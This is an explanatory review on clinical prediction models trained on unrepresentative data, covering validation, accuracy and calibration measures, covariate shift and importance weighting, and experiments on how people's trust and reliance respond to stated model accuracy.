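# Perceived Reliability of a Machine-Learning Model That Performed Well Despite an Unrepresentative Training Set

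## What do training set, test set and representative mean?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the chance that a patient has a certain condition, or will develop it, from facts such as age, blood pressure and test results. Developers build these models from the records of past patients, increasingly with machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the model until its output fits the records. They then report a score for how well the model's predictions matched what happened. The people in the records can differ from those on whom doctors will later use the model, for example by being older, sicker or more often male. A patient or doctor who hears about both the good score and the mismatch has to judge how far to believe the predictions, and may trust them too much or too little.

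### Building and testing a model

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will develop a serious infection after an operation. It has the records of 10,000 past patients, nine in ten of them men, and 1,000 of the 10,000 had such an infection. The records give each patient's age, the results of two blood tests from before the operation (albumin, a blood protein, and the white cell count) and the outcome. A simple model adds up the three inputs with weights,

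s = b0 + b1 × age + b2 × albumin + b3 × white cell count,

and turns the sum into a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The numbers b0 to b3 are the model's parameters, and training means finding values for them. The computer starts from some set of values, calculates a risk for every past patient, compares the risks with the outcomes, shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeats this until further shifts bring no gain. A neural network may have millions of parameters, but its training follows much the same course.

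The training set is the data used to set the model's parameters. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that using the same data to choose a model and to estimate its accuracy tends to make the estimate too high. The chosen model may have overfitted, which means that it fits chance features of those particular patients that will not recur in others. The usual remedy is to hold back some data as a test set, which is used only to measure performance. Here the hospital draws 7,000 patients at random for training and keeps the other 3,000, with 300 infections among them, as the test set. Developers who look at the test result, change the model and test again have started to train on the test set.

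Researchers call this kind of testing validation. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) defines validating a prediction model as establishing that it works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data produced it. Internal validation uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, as the hospital does with its 3,000 patients. External validation uses data from a different place, period or population, such as other hospitals in the region.

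In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) call it unhelpful and arguably misleading to describe a model as "validated" just because someone has run a validation study, since many models do poorly in such studies. They also object to the common view that randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets is a methodological strength. The two sets share no patients, but they come from the same source, so they are hardly independent. Splitting a small dataset also leaves too few patients for either training or testing, and the guide recommends methods that reuse all the data, such as refitting the model on many random resamples.

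The target population is the people on whom doctors will use the model. For the infection model, we assume this is all adults who have this operation anywhere in the region, and that half of them are women.

### Accuracy, sensitivity, AUC and calibration

The model predicts each patient's risk of infection, but a doctor has to either act or not, so the hospital sets a threshold and decides to flag every patient with a predicted risk of 20% or more for closer monitoring. Among the 3,000 test patients, the model flags 400, and 210 of those go on to have an infection.

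Sensitivity is the share of patients with an infection whom the model flags, which is 210 of 300, or 70%. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. The model correctly flagged 210 patients with an infection and correctly left 2,510 patients without one unflagged, so its accuracy is 2,720 of 3,000, or 91%. That is only slightly better than the 90% a program would score by flagging nobody, because nine in ten patients never have an infection.

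The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher predicted risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. If the outcome is infection and the infected patient has the higher predicted risk in 80 of 100 such pairs, the AUC is 0.80. Random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. There is no universal pass mark. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, note that 0.8 may count as high in fields with strong predictors, and 0.6 where prediction is harder.

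Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If 500 patients each have a predicted risk of about 10%, about 50 of them should develop an infection. If 100 do, the predicted risk is half the true risk for these patients.

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

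Calibration can also look right on average but be poor in part of the range of predicted risks. Riley and colleagues used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The AUC was 0.81, and there were 1.01 times as many deaths as the model predicted. However, the predictions were too high for patients with predicted risks above about 20%.

### Representative of whom, and in what respect

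A dataset is representative only of a particular population and in particular respects, and both need stating. This is why Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, call representativeness "a relational property". The hospital's 10,000 records may match the region's surgical patients closely in age but poorly in sex. If difficult cases go to this hospital, its records will also be unrepresentative in severity of illness, and its laboratory may measure albumin differently from the others. Nobody can check every characteristic, and Sikorski and colleagues quote a warning from the *Dictionary of Epidemiology* that a match on the factors someone has checked does not justify assuming a match on the rest. Some mismatches are harmless, such as having too many patients whose surnames begin with M.

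Even when the target population is fixed, "representative" has more than one meaning. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found no generally accepted definition. Two of the senses they describe matter most for prediction models. A "miniature" has the same proportions as the population, so a group making up 1% of patients makes up 1% of the data. "Coverage" requires only that every relevant group be present, in any proportion, so a dataset with good coverage may deliberately include far more of a small group than a miniature would. People who object that a training set has too few women usually have the first sense in mind and mean that women make up a smaller share of the set than of the target population.

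Whether a training set is representative can depend on which population it is compared with. Developers trained one kidney injury model on US veterans, 94% of whom were men. The proportion of men may well be similar among patients at veterans' hospitals, but it is plainly different among hospital patients in general.

A random split does not correct a mismatch between a dataset and the people on whom the model will be used. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that a randomly chosen test set is representative of the original dataset, not necessarily of those people. If nine in ten of the hospital's records belong to men, about nine in ten of its test patients will be men too. Reporting guidelines therefore set a separate requirement for test data. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) by Collins, Moons and colleagues, a checklist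 for papers on clinical prediction models, treats a match between the training data and the model's intended patients as an ideal, but says that the data used for evaluation "should be" representative of those patients.

Making a sample larger does little to make it representative. UK Biobank, a British health study, has more than 500,000 participants, but it recruited only people aged 40 to 69. Chiolero (2026) reports in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* that 5.5% of the nine million people invited took part, and that they were healthier and better educated than the general population. Chiolero also describes a survey of US Facebook users in early 2021 that drew 250,000 responses a week and overestimated covid-19 vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points. A carefully run panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure. Chiolero concludes that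 researchers should worry less about whether a sample is representative and more about how far its findings carry over to a specified population. Knowing that a sample's make-up differs from the population's is not enough to determine how much harm the difference does.

### Four meanings of "it performed well"

Given these definitions, the claim that a model performed well can mean more than one thing, and some of those meanings are much stronger evidence of reliability than others.

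The weakest reading of "performed well" is that the model fits its training set. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues call this apparent performance, and they measured how misleading it can be. Using data on 20,207 patients from a clinical trial in trauma care, they repeatedly fitted a model for death within 28 days to samples of different sizes. Ten of the model's 14 inputs were noise. The AUC was 0.815 with all the data, but in small samples the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The gap shrank as the samples grew and was negligible in very large ones.

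A good score on held-out data from the same source is better evidence, because it guards against overfitting. The infection model's sensitivity of 70% is such a score. It is also the model's headline performance, the single overall score that developers announce, averaged over everyone in the test set.

Someone at another hospital needs to know how well the model performs in the target population. That figure can differ from the headline figure even if the model and the disease stay the same. Suppose the 300 infected test patients were 270 men and 30 women, and the model flagged 195 of the men (72%) and 15 of the women (50%). Together these are the 210 patients behind the headline sensitivity of 70%. In a region where half of the infected patients are women, the same two rates would give a sensitivity of 61%.

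The hardest claim to support is that the model does well in each group within the target population. The relevant figures for this claim are the 72% and the 50%. They are examples of subgroup performance, meaning the same measure computed for a single group. Such figures are often imprecise. The test set has only 30 infected women, for example, so the true rate for women could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

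In *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) stress that accuracy and AUC describe performance across a whole range of patients, so a doctor cannot use them alone to decide whether to believe the prediction for an individual patient. Their example is the Framingham risk score, a widely used estimate of heart disease risk, which has high overall accuracy but may underestimate early disease of the arteries in some women.

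### Reliability, perceived reliability, trust and reliance

A model's actual reliability is how dependable its predictions are for the people doctors use it on, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Perceived reliability is how dependable a person believes those predictions are. A researcher might measure it by asking, "For how many of 100 patients like you would this model be right?" A patient who answers 95 when the correct number is 70 overestimates the model's reliability, perhaps for good reasons.

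Trust is broader than this belief. Most researchers start from a definition by John Lee and Katrina See, which Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) adopt in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers measure attitudes by questionnaire, and they usually combine the 12 items of the most common one for AI into a single score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that practice. In that study, 1,485 people watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and their answers fell into two factors, trust and distrust, although the questionnaire's design assumed one. A middling score might therefore come from someone with no strong feelings or from someone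 with a good deal of both trust and distrust.

Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person follows the model's advice. One measure is the "weight of advice", which is how far the person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees a prediction of 30% and settles on 15% has a weight of advice of 0.25. The first estimate is needed because a doctor who would have said 30% anyway agrees with the model without relying on it.

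Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. People also sometimes rely on a system they have little trust in because they have to use it. Confusing measures of trust and reliance can make studies seem to disagree when they don't. Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies of whether explaining a model's output raises trust. One reported that it did, but defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the prediction. The other measured trust with a survey scale and found no effect.

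Even a good model is sometimes wrong, so more reliance is not always better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the term "appropriate reliance" only for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor who follows it every time over-relies on it ten times.

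Direct evidence on this is still limited. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them tested novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced clinicians. An earlier review, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), found that only about 26% of studies used any behavioural measure of whether people's trust was appropriate.

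## What can a good overall score show about a model trained on unrepresentative data?

Suppose a patient hears that a model was right about 89% of the people in its test set, and that 94% of the people in its training set were men. Whether the shortage of women in the training set should lower the patient's confidence depends mostly on who was in the test set and how the developers reported the result.

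### The case for ignoring the training data

A test measures what a model does, however it was built. If someone made up a prediction formula, and it then gave the right answer for 2,670 of 3,000 patients picked at random from the target population, that would be good evidence that the formula is right about 89% of the time in that population. The same reasoning applies to a model that learned only from men. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe modern machine learning as trial and error on this principle: "Anything goes as far as training is concerned", so long as the model does well in testing.

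The mathematical support comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a test result is likely to stray from the truth. Call the model's accuracy in the target population A, and its accuracy on n test patients Â. For any margin t,

P(|Â − A| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

With 3,000 test patients, the right-hand side falls to 5% at a margin of 2.5 percentage points, so before the test there is at least a 95% chance that the result will be within 2.5 points of the true accuracy. With 12,000 patients, the margin is about 1.2 points. The formula includes the number of test patients but nothing about the training set. For k finished models tested on the same patients, the 2 in front becomes 2k, so with 100 models and 3,000 patients the margin is 3.7 points.

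The argument is sound, but it applies only when the test patients are independent random draws from the target population. This rules out treating 3,000 patients from one hospital as a random sample of a region, or counting 3,000 admissions of 1,000 people as 3,000 independent draws.

The developers must also have finished the model before they looked at the test results. Suppose they try 1,000 versions, each with a true accuracy of 88% but making different mistakes. On 3,000 test patients, the best version would score nearly 90% by chance alone. If the developers fixed all 1,000 versions beforehand, the inequality still applies to the best one, with a margin of 4.2 points. If they used earlier test results to design later versions, the models are no longer independent of the test data and the guarantee no longer holds. Hardt and Recht note that popular test sets often go through tens of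 thousands of evaluations.

Finally, the population must not change. Grote and colleagues give the example of covid-19, whose early symptoms lost much of their predictive value as the virus mutated. They also stress that the guarantee applies only before anyone draws the test patients. An unlucky sample can still mislead the developers, who could not tell from the sample itself that it was unlucky.

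A model's score depends heavily on who the test patients are, so Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, object to calling a model "valid" without saying for whom. Their example is T-MACS, which predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers tested it in Manchester hospitals, and that result is of limited value to a hospital in London. By the same reasoning, if the developers' own data are plentiful and already match the intended patients, a careful internal validation may be enough, without a test in new places.

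### How the mix of patients changes the score

A model's overall error is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the patients multiplied by the error rate in that group. With two groups,

overall error = share of men × men's error + share of women × women's error.

If a model is right for 90% of men and 70% of women, its overall accuracy on a test set that is 94% male is 0.94 × 90% + 0.06 × 70% = 88.8%, which is the figure its developers announce. In a population that is half women, the same model's accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%.

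Suppose the target population is 94% male, as it might be at a veterans' hospital. Then 88.8% is the model's correct overall accuracy for that population, but the model is still wrong for three in ten of the women treated there.

A reader can learn very little about a group this small from an average. If all they know is that the accuracy was 88.8% and that 94% of the test patients were men, the accuracy for women could be anything from 0% to 100%. A model that was wrong for every woman would reach 88.8% overall by being right for 94.5% of men, while one that was right for every woman would need to be right for only 88.1% of men. In a population that is half women, the first model would have an overall accuracy of 47% and the second 94%.

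The same calculation works for sensitivity if each group is weighted by its share of the patients who have the outcome. This is how the infection model's sensitivity fell from 70% to 61%. The calculation does not work for the AUC, because many of the patient pairs used to compute it consist of one man and one woman.

A model can be more accurate for smaller or disadvantaged groups than for others. Hardt and Recht describe a standard model that uses 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It is right for about 85% of people overall, but for 91% of Black people and nearly 93% of women. Almost everyone in those two groups earned less than $50,000, so a prediction of low income was nearly always correct. Hardt and Recht call this result untypical, but it is a reason to measure accuracy for each group instead of guessing it from the group's size.

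### What the training data adds to a test result

Developers who randomly split a 94% male dataset get a test set that is also about 94% male. If they report a score of 88.8% and the target population is half women, the make-up of the training set is valuable because readers can use it to infer which mix of patients produced the score. It also gives some reason to suspect that the model does worse for women, since it had few of them to learn from. It is then sensible to read 88.8% as a rough figure for men and to treat the figure for women as unknown.

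If the developers instead test the model on a random sample of the target population and report only the average, the result will be about 80%. That figure is accurate regardless of the training set, but it doesn't show how the errors divide between men and women. In an evenly split population, an average of 80% is compatible with anything from 60% to 100% accuracy for women, and the shortage of women in the training data makes the lower part of that range more plausible. So the training data is still useful for judging which group gets more of the errors, even though it adds nothing to the test's estimate of the overall error rate.

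Suppose the developers use the same representative sample and report 90% for men and 70% for women. We can then learn almost nothing more about either group's average from the training data. If a woman knows the 70% figure and marks the model down further because only 6% of the training set were women, she is counting the same problem twice. A hospital with a different mix of men and women can work out its own figure, as Sperrin and colleagues suggest. If 30% of its patients are women, it should expect 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%, provided its men and women resemble those in the test.

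Even then, the training data can still matter somewhat. A score based on few women is imprecise (with 180 women, Hoeffding's margin is ten points), and the training data is a reasonable second source of evidence about how the model performs on them. The model may also do worse on women over 80 than on women in general, and the report may not show their results separately. Performance can also change when circumstances do. Grote and colleagues describe models that classify disease from annotations on the edges of medical images, which works only where the annotations happen to correlate with the disease. Knowing what was in the training data can help people anticipate failures that the test could not reveal.

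Some philosophers would give more weight to how a model was developed. Grote and colleagues discuss "computational reliabilism", which treats validation as one ground for trusting a model, alongside trials under varied conditions, a record of successful use and expert judgement. On this view, the make-up of the training set could still matter after a good test result, though the test result should count for more in judging how often the model is right.

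### When a skewed sample still gives a good model

Statistical theory is less strict about unrepresentative training data than guidance for developers, which often treats it as a defect in itself. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, for example, warns that models without representative training data will probably fail to generalise to real-world settings.

In the simplest setting, covariate shift, the distribution of the model's inputs (covariates), such as age and blood results, differs between the training data and the target population, but patients with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both. If x is the inputs and y is the outcome, p(x) differs between the two populations but p(y | x) does not. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ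 in demographic make-up but have the same relation between symptoms and disease.

The usual correction is importance weighting, which makes each training patient count in proportion to

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x).

If the training set is 94% male and the target population is half women, and the two differ in no other way, each man gets a weight of 0.50/0.94 = 0.53 and each woman a weight of 0.50/0.06 = 8.3. The computer then searches for the parameters that minimize the weighted error. This helps because, for any given model, the weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the error in the target population (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023, *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*). Applying the same weights to the 94% male test set lowers the overall score from 88.8% to 80%.

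Giving underrepresented patients more weight in training is often unnecessary. Suppose the risk of a complication rises slowly with age, from 5% at 40 to 7% at 60, and then steeply, to 27% at 80. A straight-line model fitted mainly to patients under 60 will follow the gentle slope and predict a risk not far above 9% for an 80-year-old. Giving the older patients more weight brings the line closer to their actual risk. A model that can fit a curve doesn't require this weighting if it has enough older patients to learn from, because it can fit both slopes.

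The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that, for simple models, weighting matters when the model cannot represent the true relation. Gogolashvili and colleagues extended this result to kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the training data grow, the unweighted model approaches the best available fit for the training population, while the weighted model approaches the best available fit for the target population. If the model can represent the true relation, the two fits are identical.

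Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, tried this on real data. They trained models on 90,000 UK Biobank participants to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000 participants, in some runs with a different age mix. When the ages differed, weighting improved a simple linear model but worsened a flexible model that adds up many small decision trees. The flexible model beat the linear one with or without the age mismatch. That partly supports the theory, but both kinds of model did best when the training and test participants had the same age mix, so flexibility reduced the harm from a skewed sample without removing it.

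Weighting can do harm because it lets a few patients dominate. If 420 of 7,000 training patients are women and the data are weighted to an even split between women and men, an average over all 7,000 is about as precise as one over 1,580 patients from an evenly split sample. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes standard importance weighting as unstable in finite samples. One compromise, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also credits to Shimodaira, raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 0.5, each woman counts about four times as much as each man, instead of about 16 times.

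### How the conditions fail

Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the training set. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure model trained only on men. A flexible model can only extrapolate from them to women. Weighting does little better when a group is nearly absent. If 15 of 3,000 patients were women, each would need a weight of 100 to represent a population that is half women, and those 15 people would carry half of the total weight. Combinations of inputs can also be missing or rare. A training set may have plenty of women and plenty of people over 80 but hardly any women over 80.

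The other condition is that similar patients have the same risk in both populations. This can fail just because the model lacks an input. Suppose a model uses a blood test but not the patient's sex. Among patients with a certain result, 10% of men and 20% of women develop the disease. If 94% of the training patients with that result are men, the model learns a risk of 10.6%. In a population where half of the patients with that result are women, the correct risk is 15%. Men's risk and women's risk are the same in both populations, so adding sex as an input would solve the problem. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that changes in the relation between inputs and outcome are common in tabular data, the form that most patient records take, and suggests that missing variables are often the reason.

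The way patients enter a dataset can also alter the relation a model learns. Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which a model estimates a tumour's size from the brightness of a scan, which equals the tumour's size plus the dose of a contrast agent. If researchers discard scans because of how the image looks, the relation between brightness and size stays the same among the remaining scans, but it changes if patients with low doses tend to drop out. Suppose the remaining patients all had a dose of 4. The model learns that a brightness of 10 means a tumour of size 6, but for a new patient with a dose of 2, the same brightness means a tumour of size 8.

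Some changes are easy to repair. Dockès and colleagues point out that if a disease is rarer in the target population but looks the same in those who have it, Bayes' rule can correct the predictions without retraining. If the infection rate is 5% instead of the 10% in the training data, a predicted risk of 20% becomes about 11%.

Researchers cannot tell from inputs alone whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. They have to collect outcomes in the target population and compare them with the model's predictions, and that comparison would test the model's performance even without the theory of covariate shift. The theory explains how a model trained on unrepresentative data can perform well, but it gives little assurance that a particular model does.

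### The dispute over representativeness in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have also debated whether a study's participants need to resemble the people it is meant to inform. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argued that they generally do not when the aim is to study causes. In their view, a representative sample leads to particular statements about the world, while science aims at general statements about nature. They thought scientists reach those general statements by skilfully controlling for confounders, which are factors that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome.

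Elwood (2013) largely agreed in a reply, *On representativeness*, observing that doctors choose treatments based on trials done years earlier in other countries, and that people apply genetic findings from fruit flies to humans. But Elwood distinguished studies of cause and effect from studies that measure how often something occurs, for which representativeness is "critical". A recent primer, *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, makes much the same distinction.

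Sikorski and colleagues think the 2013 argument failed to separate two purposes. To adapt their example, suppose a drug works better in older patients, who are rare in the target population. A sample with equal numbers of young and old patients is better for learning how the effect varies with age. A sample that matches the population is better for estimating the drug's average effect there, unless the researchers already know the population's age distribution and can reweight. *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher, 2014) is therefore partly right, since a matching sample may contain too few people from a small subgroup.

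UK Biobank, which had a low response rate, has become the test case for unrepresentative data. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* cites a comparison with 18 other cohort studies, in which risk factors had effects in similar directions but of different sizes. Chiolero describes later work that reweighted the participants to resemble the population the study had meant to cover. Nearly all the associations examined were biased, and some changed sign. These were simple associations between pairs of demographic variables, so they do not refute a claim about carefully controlled causal studies. They are more troubling for prediction, because prediction models rely on associations whether or not anyone has controlled for confounding.

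The case against representativeness therefore does not apply to testing prediction models. An accuracy of 80% means that the model is right for 80% of patients in some population. This is a frequency, so it is the kind of measurement for which Elwood thought representativeness was critical.

More of the argument applies to training. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) notes that if there is no unmeasured confounding, estimating a treatment's effect reduces to a covariate shift problem, so the two fields share some mathematics. In both, it can be a good idea to deliberately recruit a small group in a higher proportion than its share of the population.

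Dockès and colleagues say that restricting a clinical study to one kind of person can reduce variance and help statistical testing, but makes predictions worse, particularly for the people left out. A causal effect that depends on biology common to everyone may well hold outside the group researchers studied. A prediction model also uses associations that arise from how a hospital treats, tests or admits its patients, and there is much less reason to expect those to hold elsewhere.

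## How far do people judge a model by its stated accuracy?

Patients and doctors who see a model's stated accuracy can seldom check whether the test patients resembled the people who will get its predictions. Several experiments have measured how much weight people give to stated accuracy. In most of them, the participants were members of the public recruited online who made everyday rather than medical predictions, so the results are better evidence about general habits than about treatment decisions.

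### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, 2019) asked 1,994 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether one person in each of 40 real speed dates wanted to see the other again. For each date, participants read a profile, made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Each participant's instructions gave the model's accuracy on a large dataset of speed daters as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions, so any difference in how often people followed them came from the stated figure.

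In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that people told that a model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. The effect was modest. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Final answers agreed with the model about 75% of the time when no figure was given and about 80% of the time when the figure was 90% or 95%. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

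Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates. After that, the accuracy participants had originally read accounted for only about 1% of the variation in switching. Agreement with the model rose in every group, even among people who had been given a figure of 90% or 95%. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves, since only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well as the model.

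Yin and colleagues also varied the observed accuracy. In an experiment with 757 people, those told that the model was 90% accurate still relied on it more than those told 60%, after it had got all of the first 20 dates right. When it had got only 55% right, there was no detectable difference. In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were 50% and 90%, and they affected reliance even after an observed accuracy of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap made the effect easier to detect. A poor record therefore weakens the influence of the stated accuracy but may not remove it.

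It can be reasonable to doubt a model's stated accuracy after seeing it perform worse. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 16 or fewer of 20 predictions right about 13% of the time, so an observed accuracy of 80% is weak evidence against a stated 90%. It would get 11 or fewer right less than 0.01% of the time, so an observed 55% is a strong sign that the stated accuracy does not hold for these cases. A user would see a gap like this if the test set differed badly from the target population. But a patient usually sees only one prediction, about themselves, and so cannot make this comparison.

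*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same task with 1,224 people and also asked them how likely each prediction was to be correct, which comes close to measuring perceived reliability directly. Among people whose model went on to score 55% on the first 20 dates, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the rate of switching by 5.5 percentage points and this estimate by only 2.7. The screen also showed the model's confidence in each prediction, which gave people another number to use and may partly explain the small effect on the estimate. After feedback, the difference between an observed accuracy of 55% and one of 95% shifted switching by 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the difference in stated accuracy.

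### A low figure can also increase reliance

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half the reviews in the collection were fake, and people working alone got 51.1% right, about the same as guessing. A model got 87% right. People who saw its predictions without any accuracy figure got 61.9% right, and people who were also told that it was 87% accurate got 74.6% right.

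Lai and Tan then gave other participants false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% and 50% for the same model. People followed its predictions somewhat less as the figure fell, but even at 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, they followed them more than people who saw no figure. When the researchers added that 50% meant the model was correct 5 out of 10 times, people followed it about 10% less often, close to the rate among people who saw no figure.

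This partly conflicts with the speed-dating results, in which stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had much the same effect as stating none. The tasks differed, and people may have been more willing to accept any help with reviews because they were so bad at judging them. Lai and Tan also found that people followed the model more when random words in a review were highlighted. Some of the effect of stating an accuracy may therefore come from showing any figure, regardless of its size.

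### What people use when they have no score

Users sometimes don't see a model's accuracy score, because developers don't publish one or nobody passes it on. Lu and Yin (2021) studied this situation in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, again using speed dates. They first ran a pilot to find speed dates for which most people confidently made the same prediction, right or wrong. They then gave 20 of these dates to 301 new participants, each with one of three models. Each model was right on 70% of the dates, but the three matched the majority's predictions on 40%, 70% and 100% of them.

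Participants never learned how accurate their model was. On ten further dates, whose outcomes people found hard to predict, the three models made identical predictions. People more often switched to the model's prediction when it had always matched the majority than when it had matched the majority on 40% of dates, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also guessed that the model that always matched was more accurate, and rated it as more competent and reliable. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

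Judging a model in this way works if people's confident judgements are mostly correct, but otherwise it favours models that make the same mistakes as their users. Suppose a doctor learned to recognise a disease mainly in men, and a model learned to recognise it from mostly male records. The two may agree about a woman because both miss the same signs, and the doctor could take the agreement as evidence that the model is reliable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people also examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

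In another experiment, confidently disagreeing with the model made people rely on it less, but only if they had also felt confident about the dates where they agreed with it.

People seem to stop judging a model by how often it agrees with them once they are told its accuracy. Lu and Yin repeated the first experiment with 466 people and, after the first 20 dates, told them that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those dates. How much people then relied on the model depended on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a detectable effect of its own.

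### Equal performance or a higher average

In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) tested what people do when they can see how a model's performance differs between groups. Across three experiments, more than 1,500 participants chose between two models that would invest money, after seeing each model's past returns for men and for women. One model returned the same to both, and the other had a higher average but favoured one gender. For example, one might return 50% to everyone, and the other 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. The researchers told participants that more accurate models earned higher average returns.

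In the main experiment, which had 1,326 participants after exclusions, women chose the equal model 48.7% of the time and men 35.9%. Some participants invested for themselves and others for a client whose gender they did not know.

| Investing for | Unequal model favours | Men choosing the equal model | Women choosing the equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Participant's own gender | 17.3% | 26.1% |
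| Themselves | The other gender | 49.6% | 68.5% |
| A client | Participant's own gender | 35.0% | 41.6% |
| A client | The other gender | 41.7% | 58.4% |

Self-interest clearly mattered, since most men and women chose the unequal model when it favoured them, but it does not explain all their choices. In some rounds, the unequal model paid one gender the same as the equal model did and paid the other gender more. Men chose the unequal model in 69.3% of such cases and women in 41.4%.

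People's choices also depended on the size of the gap. In an experiment with 410 people, the equal model always returned 50% and the unequal one averaged 60%. When the unequal model returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, both did better with it, and only 25.7% of participants chose the equal model. When it returned 35% and 85%, one gender did much worse with it, and 58% chose the equal model. Most participants would therefore give up ten points of average return to prevent a large loss for one group, but not if both groups gained from the unequal model.

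A one-line warning could have a large effect even when it was false. In an experiment with 209 people, 38.0% chose the equal model when there was no warning. The share was 54.2% when a warning above the unequal model described it as unfair to a specific gender, and 25.4% when the same warning appeared above the equal model, even though the returns on the screen contradicted the warning.

Participants had no money at stake, and people may tolerate less inequality in medical errors than in investment returns. Participants were also shown the returns for each group, so the experiments are no evidence that people would suspect a gap if they saw only a good average.

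### What patients look for on a device label

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to clinical practice among these. The researchers showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Each participant saw 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight ways, and the table gives the estimated effect of each on the chance that a participant would choose the device.

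| Change to the label | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Adds regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High instead of low performance | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Adds oversight by a health care provider | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Adds the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Opt-in instead of opt-out data sharing | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Adds endorsement by experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
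| External instead of internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
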